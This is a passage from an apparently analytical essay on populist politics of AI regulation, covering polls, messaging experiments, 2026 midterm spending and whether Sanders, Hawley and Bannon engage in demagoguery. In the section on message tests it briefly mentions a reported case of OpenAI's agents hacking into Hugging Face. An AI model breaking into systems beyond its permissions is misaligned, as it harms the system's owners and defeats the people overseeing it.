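| Government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 68% | 80% | 58% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 (Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
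| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 (Public Citizen) | 80% | 88% | 79% |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 2026 | 76% | 80% | 73% |

Republicans and Democrats differ most on whether the government is doing enough and least on what it should aim for. Some Republicans may interpret a question about the government's record as a question about Trump. If so, a Republican politician could gain more support by proposing a safety rule than by criticising the president for not having one.

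#### Who should make the rules?

Answers about who should regulate AI depend heavily on the options a survey offers. In the Annenberg Center's survey from February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent were unsure. People who want federal leadership don't necessarily support preemption, because they could want Congress to act first and still let states add their own rules.

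When Fox News offered more options, 28 percent of voters chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and only 11 percent the president, whom Bannon wants to rely on. The industry came first despite the distrust, but 61 percent chose some part of government.

### Bans, pauses and data centres

Support for regulation can hide disagreement about how strict it should be. When Quinnipiac asked what the federal government should do about AI-generated images and audio in political ads, 45 percent wanted campaigns to disclose their use of AI, 38 percent wanted a complete ban, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. Republicans preferred disclosure to a ban by 51 to 32 percent, while Democrats slightly preferred a ban. A politician could truthfully say that 83 percent of Americans want rules for these ads, but just over half of that group chose disclosure rather than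 a ban.

The same caution applies to a pause in AI development. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a complete halt or be content with a month of safety tests before each release. The Gallup result shows that most people would accept some delay, but not how many would support the Sanders and Casar bill, which goes much further.

Opposition to local data centres is easier to interpret because the question is about a specific decision. In the Quinnipiac poll, people opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65 to 24 percent. Among opponents, 72 percent cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise.

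Opposition to new data centres also grew quickly in 2026. In the Annenberg Center's two surveys, the share of adults against new data centres in their area rose from 49 percent in February and March to 61 percent in June and July. Among Republicans it rose from 39 to 54 percent. Most people took part in both surveys, and opposition rose by a similar amount among them, so a change in who took part can't explain the increase.

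Over the same four months, there was no statistically significant change in the share who thought the government had done too little on AI or in the share who expected AI to harm the country. The campaign against data centres can therefore gain support without making people more worried about AI. These polls also don't show support for Sanders's national moratorium, since a homeowner who objects to a data centre nearby may be happy to see one built in another state.

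### Do elites want different rules?

If populists are right that ordinary people and elites want different things, the two groups should make different choices when offered the same policies. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this as part of a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They recruited at least 2,000 adults in each country from online panels, with quotas for age, gender and education.

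They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each proposal had three features:

- **Aim:** to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation.
- **Author:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

Each person judged nine pairs of proposals, three each about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals' features varied at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could calculate how much each feature changed a proposal's chance of being chosen. Aiming for safety rather than innovation raised that chance by about 12 percentage points. On average, people also preferred rules written by a government and rules that were international, but each of these effects was roughly a quarter as large.

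Preferences about who should write AI rules varied by country. People in Brazil slightly preferred technology firms, while those in India and South Africa had no clear preference. Americans preferred government authorities but had no clear preference between national and international rules, so the survey offers little evidence of American support for the treaty that Sanders wants. On AI at work, the subject that populists discuss most, people across the seven countries had no clear preference between government and company rules.

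Lundgren and Tallberg then compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 who had none of these. The two groups had broadly the same preferences, but the effect of a safety aim was 8.5 percentage points smaller among the elite. This gives some support to the populist suspicion that well-off people worry less about safety. But the elite's preference for government over company authority was also 8.6 points stronger. Neither Sanders nor Bannon wants the combination found among the non-elite respondents, who cared more about safety but were more willing to let technology firms write the rules.

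Lundgren and Tallberg did not plan this comparison before collecting the data, so other researchers should repeat it before anyone relies on it. Their elite also differs from the one populists attack. It would include a well-paid dentist who neither owns an AI company nor studies AI.

They say the difference fits other surveys, and cite a 2025 Pew Research Center report comparing AI experts with the American public. But AI experts are a different group, and many of them know the risks well, so a gap between dentists and shop assistants is weak evidence of what AI researchers want. Bevan cites a 2024 Pew survey of the public in which 58 percent thought the government had not gone far enough in regulating AI and 21 percent thought it had gone too far.

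### Does distrust lead people to support rules?

Distrust of technology companies does not seem to make people more likely to want AI regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, agreement that AI requires regulation was not significantly associated with trust in technology firms, trust in government or left–right ideology. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation, as were those who knew more about AI.

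Distrust did matter when people chose who should write the rules. Those who trusted technology companies had a weaker preference for government authority, but still slightly preferred it. An appeal against AI billionaires might therefore do more to turn people against self-regulation than to convince them that AI needs regulating, which most already believe.

Political alignment mattered more in an earlier German study. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews conducted with 1,506 people in June 2023. Support for legal requirements depended strongly on people's political alignment and on whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate. The researchers measured alignment by voting intention, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg asked about economic questions such as income equality, which may explain part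 of the difference in results.

Neither study measured populist attitudes, so neither can show whether people with those attitudes are more likely to support AI rules than people who merely dislike technology companies.

### What can people with little knowledge tell us?

Many people answer these questions without knowing much about AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 53 percent said they knew "just some" or "hardly anything" about it, and only 23 percent of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents answered three simple factual questions correctly. Such people can still know that they want more caution, or that they don't want a data centre nearby, but their answers are a poor guide to technical choices, such as how much computing power should trigger a safety test. Their answers may also change. Among people who took both Annenberg surveys, answers about local data centres had a correlation of 0.55,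 where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people may have changed their answers because they learned about a real project. But knowledge doesn't seem to weaken the desire for safety, since the people who answered all three of Lundgren and Tallberg's questions correctly preferred safety over innovation about as strongly as everyone else did.

### How much does AI matter to voters?

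Someone can worry about AI and still vote based on food prices. Most of the available survey questions cover only AI, so they measure concern rather than salience, which depends on how AI compares with other issues.

Concern has risen quickly by some measures. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, according to Quinnipiac. The share who expected it to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. But only 30 percent of employed people were concerned about losing their own job to AI, up from 21 percent. This may limit the issue's effect on elections if people vote more on threats to themselves than on threats to the economy.

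Other measures show a less steady change. Gallup (2026) found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less positive about AI after two years of improving attitudes. Yet Navigator Research found that 46 percent were favourable to AI and 45 percent unfavourable in early October 2026, compared with 42 and 51 percent a month earlier. This improvement came after a September in which Sanders and Bannon shared a stage and AI companies called for a slowdown, so prominent warnings don't necessarily turn people against the technology. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that many people who worry about AI also use it regularly, which helps to explain why.

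Right-wing populists have a harder audience than left-wing populists because Republicans are less worried about AI than Democrats are. In May, 44 percent of Republicans said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 35 percent of Democrats, according to Axios (2026). Axios suggested that Trump's support for AI might be reassuring his party. In September, 53 percent of Democrats but only 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks very serious (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

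Winsor calls AI "an increasingly salient populist issue", and several Democratic strategists interviewed for the article described 2028 as the "AI election". They have a reason to be optimistic about the issue, because they want their party to campaign against the industry. Yet even they pointed to 2028 rather than the 2026 midterms, which were less than two months away.

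## Does blaming technology elites win support, elections or laws?

In most experiments on populist messages, blaming an elite changes few minds on its own. These experiments weren't about AI and mostly tested attacks on politicians, so they are indirect evidence of how people respond to attacks on AI billionaires. Elections and votes in Congress offer more direct evidence, but it's much harder to tell what caused their results.

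### Experiments on populist messages

In early 2017, Bos and colleagues (2020) ran one of the largest experiments, showing an invented online news story to 8,286 people in 15 countries, all European except Israel. The story predicted that people's purchasing power would fall. One version gave only the facts, while the others presented the nation's people as victims and blamed politicians, immigrants or both. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the economy would decline and that policy needed to change.

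Blaming politicians raised agreement by 0.08 points on that scale, a real but tiny effect. Blaming immigrants lowered it by 0.12 points. On average, blaming politicians didn't make people more willing to share the story, discuss it or sign a petition. But among the quarter of participants who felt most deprived compared with others, it raised willingness by 0.11 to 0.19 points. Attacks on AI billionaires might likewise do more to mobilize people who already feel cheated than to persuade anyone else.

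Voting for a candidate is a tougher test of populist messages than agreeing with a news story. In *The (in)effectiveness of populist rhetoric*, Dai and Kustov (2023) asked 1,004 Americans to choose between invented candidates in a primary for their own party. Each person saw four pairs of candidates. The campaign messages varied at random in their positions on immigration and the economy, and in whether they praised ordinary people, attacked elites in moral terms or rejected pluralism.

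None of the populist features had a significant effect on people's choices, even among participants with populist attitudes. The estimates make an effect of more than four percentage points in either direction unlikely. By contrast, a candidate who took the party's usual position on the economy or immigration gained 7 to 8 points. If the same is true of AI, a candidate would gain more by proposing a rule that voters like than by insulting the people it would restrain.

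*Populism and Vote Choice*, a working paper, combines 22 studies from ten countries. On average, messages that both attacked an elite and championed the people raised a candidate's support by about four points, enough to decide a close race. The increase seems to have come from championing the people rather than from attacking the elite. Messages that only championed the people, for example by saying that citizens should have the final say, added about five points, while messages that only attacked an elite had no reliable effect.

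The results for attacks on elites also varied widely. In one German experiment, attacking economic elites, the closest match to technology billionaires, reduced support for candidates by about 19 points. Anti-elite messages did unusually badly in Germany, so American candidates would not necessarily lose as much. Still, the combined results suggest that the populist case against AI companies benefits more from arguing that the public should decide than from calling the owners corrupt, which adds little.

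Populist messages may also work by getting supporters to vote. A later American experiment with 3,502 people used a similar design but let them abstain. Having at least one populist candidate in the race raised a person's chance of voting by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 27.4 points for having at least one candidate who shared the person's position on policy.

### Tests of messages about AI

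Consultants and advocates, who often have a stake in the results, have run most of the recent message tests. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, used focus groups and dial tests, in which people rate a message moment by moment as they hear it. Its researchers planned to start with people's everyday worries about AI, then move to catastrophic risks and end with the need for regulation. They found that people needed a real example of harm before catastrophe seemed plausible. Adding the story of how OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face made "a real difference", although participants also began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

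Focus groups can't show how many votes or supporters such a story would win. But the finding is useful to anyone writing a speech about AI, because the most persuasive addition was an event listeners could look up.

A message study in The Nation (2026) compared 13 kinds of Democratic message, some of them written by the study's organisers. People said they were substantially more likely to vote for Democrats who used populist economic messages than for those who criticised Trump or warned about fascism and oligarchy. The study wasn't about AI, and people are poor judges of what would change their vote. Still, it gives Sanders a reason to talk more about wages and bills than about "oligarchs".

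*AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, may provide a more rigorous test. It randomly assigned people to different videos and information, then measured their support for AI regulation and for taxes on capital. The researchers have not yet published results.

Democratic campaigns already act as if blaming technology elites wins votes. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with ads about AI or holding technology companies to account, at an estimated cost of $60 million. Between 2020 and 2024, the group found only two Democratic ads that mentioned Big Tech. One of the new ads linked an Arizona congressman to Jeff Bezos, and another linked Nevada's governor to Trump's billionaire donors.

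Tech Oversight, an advocacy group opposed to the industry, argues that campaigns test their messages carefully before spending this much, so their choice of similar messages is evidence that those messages work. That is fair, but campaigns also copy one another. The most common ads tied technology companies and data centres to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and an ad about electricity bills might have done just as well without mentioning a billionaire.

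### The money in the 2026 midterms

The industry's main campaign group was Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants light regulation and a single federal law in place of state ones. It started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Its largest donors included investment partners Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

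Its opponents also had money from AI companies. Anthropic backed Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safety rules. Rank-and-file employees of the leading AI companies organised another group, the Guardrails Alliance, which collected small donations and attacked the technology elite with the slogan "AI billionaires are buying our elections".

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by 6 November. The industry's allies accounted for $27.9 million of this, less than the $44.4 million from safety groups and groups that Gage classes as AI populists. These figures leave out some corporate spending on state politics, such as the more than $1.2 million that a Meta-backed PAC spent on state-level primaries in Texas (Texas Tribune, 2026).

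#### Alex Bores's defeat

The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran in the June Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state law that makes major AI companies publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents promptly. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Safety groups, including Public First Action, spent $19 million to support him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

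Some of the industry-funded ads were themselves appeals against the technology elite. They attacked Bores for his support from technology billionaires and named Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster (News Times, 2026). Voters who dislike technology billionaires could therefore have turned against the candidate the industry wanted to stop.

Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39 to 35 percent with most of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* called the result one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. But Lasher was already the favourite, and a group backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Lasher promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, and on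 election night he told the two AI companies that he wouldn't be taking his cues from either of them.

The industry thus defeated one supporter of regulation, but the winner also supports it. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians that a legislator who leads a push for AI rules without consulting the industry can expect millions of dollars in hostile ads. That threat could weaken future bills even if the ads change few votes.

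### Did AI decide any races in November?

The Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, and the industry's campaign groups did badly. Their largest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, as did most of the Republicans they backed (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). All 11 candidates the two AI populist groups opposed also lost, according to Gage.

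These records are less impressive than they look, because groups choose which races to enter. In a year when the Democrats gained so many seats, a group that opposed vulnerable Republicans could have had a perfect record without changing any result. To improve its own record, the cryptocurrency industry backed dozens of candidates who were almost certain to win, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

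White's earlier tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. But most of the money came from cryptocurrency companies, so the tally provides little evidence about AI. In Nebraska, Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat despite an ad attacking him for supporting tax breaks for Meta and Zuckerberg. The cryptocurrency industry had spent almost $13.5 million against his opponent.

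Polls conflict on how much AI matters to voters. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But in a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported in June, AI ranked 29th in importance out of 39 issues, though it had risen faster than any other. The wording probably explains much of the gap, because only the Blue Rose survey ranked AI against other issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, and interest may have grown between June and November.

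Journalists also disagree about AI's role in the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to the party's use of voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) take a middle position in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, suggesting that AI fed into issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and corruption.

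Hashim's view fits the evidence best. The Democrats won in so many different places that a general swing against the president's party could explain most of the results. To show that attacks on technology companies won extra votes, someone would need to compare similar districts where the ads did and did not run.

The ballot results are much clearer, because people voted on data centres directly. Of 41 local measures in ten states, 40 went against the industry, according to Gage. Local opposition had already blocked or delayed 75 projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, about as many projects as in all of 2025, according to figures that Brookings cites. Some voters may have wanted to punish billionaires, but others may have cared only about noise or electricity bills.

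### Can Trump's party run against AI?

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued before the midterms that Republicans would find it hard to campaign against AI companies. Leicht wrote in *AI & Jobs* that a party gains little by running against something that happened while it governed, just as voters ignore a governing party's complaints about high inflation. Trump's administration had also hosted technology executives and publicly endorsed their building projects. A Republican campaign against AI would anger the party's donors in the industry, and Democrats could reply that Republicans had already betrayed workers.

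Another reason, according to Leicht, is that the people most likely to lose work to AI tend to be young, urban and Democratic, because AI threatens office jobs more than manual ones and junior staff more than senior staff. Republicans could dismiss the losses as a problem for big cities and promise their own voters construction jobs at data centres.

Events have supported parts of this argument. As Leicht expected, the Democrats ran against the technology companies, and their ads tied Republicans to Trump's donors. Leicht also expected Republicans to do badly if pollsters asked who would defend Americans against AI developers, but September polls gave neither party a clear lead on AI. The promise of data centre jobs has worked poorly so far, judging by the 40 ballot measures the industry lost.

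The argument applies better to a party than to its individual members. Hawley voted against the industry's interests while Trump was courting it, so he can attack AI companies with some credibility. A Republican presidential candidate who had served in Trump's administration would find it harder to do so.

Leicht also warned advocates of regulation not to rely on anger about jobs, because a party can respond to job losses with subsidies or retraining without regulating AI. In an interview with ChinaTalk before the midterms, Leicht expected most politicians to wait for the results before deciding what to propose, and serious legislation to follow in 2027.

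### How the ban on state AI laws fell

Populists had their clearest success in Congress in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. The ban was a form of preemption, a federal measure that blocks states from making or enforcing their own laws. The House had already passed the bill with the ban in it, and the ban met little opposition until after that vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for the bill.

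The ban came close to passing, despite the lopsided vote. Republicans held 53 of the Senate's 100 seats and needed only a simple majority to pass the budget bill, so they could lose three votes and still pass it if every Democrat opposed it. Woolf reports that Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin all rebelled, so Republicans could not lose a fourth vote.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee could have been the fourth. She and Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter, negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others then complained angrily to her staff. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that "these tech bros" should not go ten years without regulation. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn abandoned the deal less than 24 hours after announcing it. She and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat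 from Washington, proposed the amendment that removed the ban. By then the ban's supporters knew they had lost, and even Cruz voted for the amendment.

#### How much credit do populists deserve?

Bannon's intervention came at the right moment and reached the right senator, so populist pressure probably mattered. But Blackburn had other reasons to change her mind, and many of the ban's opponents had no quarrel with the technology elite:

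- **Governors:** Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas and 16 other Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to defend the states' power to protect their citizens. The same letter endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance".
- **State attorneys general:** Forty of them, from both parties, wrote to Congress against the ban in May 2025. They enforce the consumer protection laws that it threatened.
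- **Defenders of child safety laws:** Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, warned that the ban would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. She wanted Texas to keep regulation light in other respects.

Democrats and unions opposed the ban too. Without nearly all the Democratic senators, a handful of Republican rebels could not have removed it.

The governors and Paxton gave Republicans a reason to vote against the ban without opposing Trump or the industry. Bannon and Hawley made it politically risky for them to accept a compromise. A shorter ban might have survived if either group had stayed silent, but a single vote is not enough to separate their effects. The 99 senators should not all be counted as persuaded by the case against "tech bros".

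### What Congress has not passed

By early December 2026, no federal law required AI companies to test their most powerful models or get government approval before releasing them. Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill and Sanders's proposals had not become law. Populist pressure also did not stop Trump from issuing his order against state AI laws five months after the Senate vote, and the testing he later accepted was voluntary.

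Congress can pass laws about AI when the aim is narrow and few people object. In 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which targets sexual images, including AI-generated fakes, shared without the subject's consent. Both parties and Melania Trump supported the bill, and its supporters didn't need to blame billionaires to pass it.

Populists have had more success at blocking legislation than at passing it, partly because blocking takes fewer votes. Four Republican senators were enough to endanger the ban on state AI laws. A new testing law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a majority in the House and the president's signature.

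The midterms have improved the chances of AI legislation. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative from Massachusetts, treats the result as a mandate for AI rules and argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). But Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to split, because the party's many new members agree on little.

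The day after the election, Hashim estimated that the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and up to 261 House seats. With those numbers, a united party would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed a bill, the party would need 11 Republican senators and at least 29 Republican representatives to override the veto.

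## Are these appeals anti-expert demagoguery?

In *AI data centers* (2026), Ben Shapiro, a conservative commentator who co-founded the media company Daily Wire+, says he respects "moral populism" but considers "economic populism" self-destructive. Moral populism is the belief that ordinary people, shaped by church, family and community, often have better moral judgement than the "credentialed elite". Economic populists, he says, treat any market result that people dislike as illegitimate and want a strong government to override it.

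Shapiro thinks economic populism depends on an old lie, that the rich got rich by stealing from the poor. In his view, people who believe this have made the data centre a symbol of everything they resent. He expects China to dominate AI and later gain military superiority if the United States cripples its own industry. He also connects economic populism to arson and assassination attempts, arguing that people who see themselves as victims of society may decide that normal moral rules don't apply to them.

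His distinction doesn't sort the populists neatly. Hawley's speech is largely moral populism, since he praises the common man and warns against playing God. Moral populism is also more hostile to experts than Sanders's attacks on billionaires, because the credentialed elite it targets includes scientists. Shapiro may only mean that a degree doesn't give anyone special authority on moral questions.

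In *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), Josh Hammer, a senior editor-at-large at *Newsweek* and fellow of the Edmund Burke Foundation, attacks politicians who respond to public alarm about AI. Writing three days after Sanders and Bannon shared a stage, he calls AI the "weaponized bogeyman" of the midterms and compares the alarm to the Salem witch trials. He accepts that some regulation is necessary and that a dose of populism is healthy, but he wants leaders to stand up to a mistaken majority. He quotes Burke, the 18th-century statesman, who said that a representative betrays his voters if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion. He cites Trump, who had just called the alarm a "hoax", as an example of such leadership.

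Some of Hammer's evidence is poor. He describes a "sea change" in opinion by comparing two polls that asked different questions: a new Politico poll, in which 63 percent thought AI could "destroy humanity", and a December 2025 poll about data centres. He also warns that shutting down all data centres would end the internet, but Sanders's moratorium would stop construction and upgrades, not close existing sites. Burke's argument is more serious, but it doesn't imply any particular conclusion about AI. Under it, a representative who studied the evidence and found the danger real would have to vote for restrictions even if voters opposed them.

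James Pethokoukis, in *Luddite's lament* (2025), called Hawley's speech an "anti-AI screed". Pethokoukis writes a newsletter for readers who favour economic growth and new technology. He recalled that in 2019 Hawley complained that American innovation had dwindled to smartphones and social media, and wanted the country to cure diseases and reach for the stars again. Pethokoukis thinks AI may help do both.

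The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s to protect their livelihoods. The comparison fits Senator Hawley's proposal that only humans should drive, which would keep self-driving trucks off the road to save jobs. It fits less well when he welcomes AI that makes workers more productive, or when he promises, in an extract published by his office, to "bend the arc of this technology" towards families and labour.

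Between them, these critics accuse populists of exaggerating the danger and scapegoating successful people. The wider charge of anti-expert demagoguery is that populists also ignore the people who know most about AI, but neither Shapiro nor Hammer cites AI researchers to show that the danger is small.

### Tests for demagoguery

Patricia Roberts-Miller, a rhetoric scholar at the University of Texas at Austin, complains in *Characteristics of Demagoguery* (2012) that most people use the word "demagoguery" for effective rhetoric in a cause they dislike. She wanted a definition that wouldn't condemn every angry popular movement. *Democracy, Demagoguery, and Critical Rhetoric* (2005) defines demagoguery as polarising propaganda that leads an ingroup to hate and scapegoat an outgroup, largely by promising certainty. A speaker can be emotional and populist without being a demagogue, and some demagogues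 are calm, intellectual and elitist, like John Calhoun, the senator who defended slavery.

Her writings suggest five warning signs:

- **Polarisation:** The speaker reduces a complicated question to two sides and treats anyone who hesitates as an enemy.
- **Scapegoating:** The speaker blames an outgroup for the whole of a problem and lets other culprits off. The outgroup may be guilty of part of it.
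- **Closed reasoning:** The speaker words claims so that no evidence could disprove them, for instance by describing what a group is "essentially" like.
- **Double standards:** The speaker excuses behaviour in the ingroup that he condemns in the outgroup, or presents only the weakest version of the opposing argument.
- **Punishment in place of policy:** The speaker discusses how harshly to treat the outgroup rather than which measures would work.

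Roberts-Miller compares the signs of demagoguery to symptoms, which can be mild or severe, but she thinks a text must show both polarisation and hatefulness to qualify. In *Demagoguery vs. democracy* (2017), she adds that demagogues treat even listening to the other side as a kind of betrayal. Because her definition requires an outgroup, a speech that only frightened people with stories of killer machines would not meet it, even if the stories were very misleading.

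### Hawley on the "common man"

The harshest passage in Hawley's 2025 speech follows his quotation from Julian Huxley. Hawley says the transhumanists want to overcome "common limits, common weaknesses, common lives," then accuses them of wanting to replace common people. He says they don't mean it when they talk of curing diseases for the sake of mankind. He concludes that in seeking immortality they "become serpents" and want to rule the common man forever.

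This passage is demagogic by most of Roberts-Miller's tests. Earlier in the speech, Hawley called the serpent an "anti-human symbol of chaos and evil", and Roberts-Miller lists vermin, monsters and demonic possession among the metaphors that demagogues use for an outgroup. Hawley gets from common weaknesses to common people by a play on words, since wanting to cure a common disease doesn't mean wanting to get rid of the people who have it. He also dismisses what transhumanists say as insincere, which leaves them no way to answer him.

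The rest of the speech is better. Hawley says the future he fears is "only one possible future", then turns to measures that people can debate on their merits and that don't punish anyone for being a transhumanist, such as property rights in data and government inspection of AI systems.

### Sanders on the billionaires

Sanders was milder at Georgetown University in November 2025. According to the Georgetown Institute of Politics and Public Service's *AI*, he asked whether multibillionaires such as Musk were "staying up nights worrying about working-class people". "Probably not," he answered. "They want even more wealth and they want even more power." He then returned to his usual question of who controls AI and who benefits from it.

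Sanders was guessing at motives, but he said "probably", and he ended with a question that his opponents could answer. They could argue, for example, that customers will benefit most because competition will force the companies to cut prices. The passage shows some hostility and little polarisation, so it doesn't meet Roberts-Miller's definition.

Sen. Bernie Sanders had gone further a month earlier. In *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*, his office quoted him as blaming "the same handful of oligarchs who have rigged our economy for decades", including Musk, Zuckerberg, Bezos and Larry Ellison of Oracle. But the report he was releasing, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* (2025), traces the gap between pay and productivity to 1973, before Zuckerberg was born. His staff also blamed the decline of unions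 and earlier waves of automation. Workers may have real grievances against these four men, but Sanders was blaming them for much that other people did.

### Bannon on the "masters of the universe"

In *Steve Bannon*, an interview published by Becker (2025), Bannon said that the "tech bros" think they are "masters of the universe" and claimed that, in person, "all of them focus on one thing: eternal life". He acknowledged that some people might find this inspiring but called it "an exact mockery of God" and very dangerous.

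Bannon treats members of the technology elite as interchangeable, as demagogues typically do with an outgroup, and he relies on private conversations that nobody else can check. His concession that others might be inspired is less typical. Worse is his earlier claim in the interview that the tech bros, "at their core, do not believe in the nation-state", to which he added, "They can lie about it." If an executive said he did believe in the nation-state, Bannon could count that as another lie.

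Yet Bannon also argued about policy. He wanted the government to break up the largest technology companies, and Becker asked what would happen to voters whose retirement savings depend on those companies' shares. Bannon replied that the separate businesses would be worth more in total, a claim that may be wrong but that an economist could test.

Roberts-Miller's rule against double standards means that her tests apply to the critics too, and by those tests Hammer's and Shapiro's columns themselves show mild signs of demagoguery. Hammer calls Sanders a communist and warns leaders not to pander to "the mob". Shapiro connects a dislike of data centres with assassination, although he also says that developers shouldn't get "a blank check".

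### The estimate of 100 million lost jobs

Sanders's claim that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years comes from a model that his Senate staff built with the help of ChatGPT. They took 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from a government database and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 how far machines could automate each one within ten years. The possible answers were not at all, with a human in the loop, partly, or fully. The staff combined the answers into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks double, and converted the score into a percentage of workers displaced. They then multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation and added up the results to get 97 million.

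The weak step is the conversion from tasks to jobs. The model predicted, for example, that 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs would disappear. But if software took over 40 percent of a nurse's tasks, a hospital might keep all its nurses and let them spend more time with patients. The Senate HELP Committee minority staff said they were building on earlier work by OpenAI researchers, who found that language models could affect more than half the tasks in 46 percent of jobs, but affecting a job's tasks is very different from eliminating the job. AI has become much more capable since GPT-4.1, so that model's ratings may now understate what machines can do, but better ratings wouldn't fix the conversion.

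The staff admitted that "no one knows exactly what will happen" and called their result one potential future, but these caveats are much less prominent than the number in the title.

They also shortened some of their other evidence in a misleading way. In their summary, they quote UnitedHealth Group, a health insurer, as telling investors that "AI will direct over half of our calls". The full sentence, which they give later in a table, says that AI will direct the calls "to the best resource". The company was describing software that routes calls, which is less alarming than software that replaces the people who answer them.

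Will Rinehart, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, raised several objections in *Senator Sanders' AI Report Ignores the Data on AI and Inequality* (2025). His best one is that the model barely accounts for what it costs a firm to adopt AI or how firms rearrange work when they do. He also notes that a small change in method once cut an estimate of jobs at risk from 47 to 9 percent.

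Another of Rinehart's objections is itself misleading. He points out that 4 to 6 million American jobs end in a typical month, or 480 to 720 million over a decade, so 100 million would be about a fifth of the normal total or less. But when a waiter quits, the restaurant usually hires another. The Senate staff were predicting that the jobs themselves would disappear, which would eliminate more than half of all jobs in an economy that Rinehart says has 170 million workers.

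Hawley exaggerates more than Sanders on at least one point. He claimed that self-driving vehicles would put truckers out of work "near instantly", but even the Senate staff's model predicted the loss of only 47 percent of heavy truck drivers' jobs over ten years.

Bannon makes even grander claims about AI in general. He expects "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history", according to Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025). But some scientists and executives have been almost as dramatic. Salon also quotes the mathematician Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of a coming change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested AI could be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Bannon differs from them mainly in his certainty. He says the change is coming "as sure as the turning of the Earth".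 Hammer's comparison with Salem goes too far, because AI researchers can test the systems they warn about, whereas the experts on witchcraft had no witches to study.

### Which experts do the populists listen to?

Sanders shared the stage at Georgetown with Hinton, a Nobel laureate, who explained why he expects AI to differ from earlier technologies. Workers who lost their jobs to a machine could usually find other work, but if AI becomes as intelligent as people, it will be able to do the new jobs too. Hinton gave call centres as an early example.

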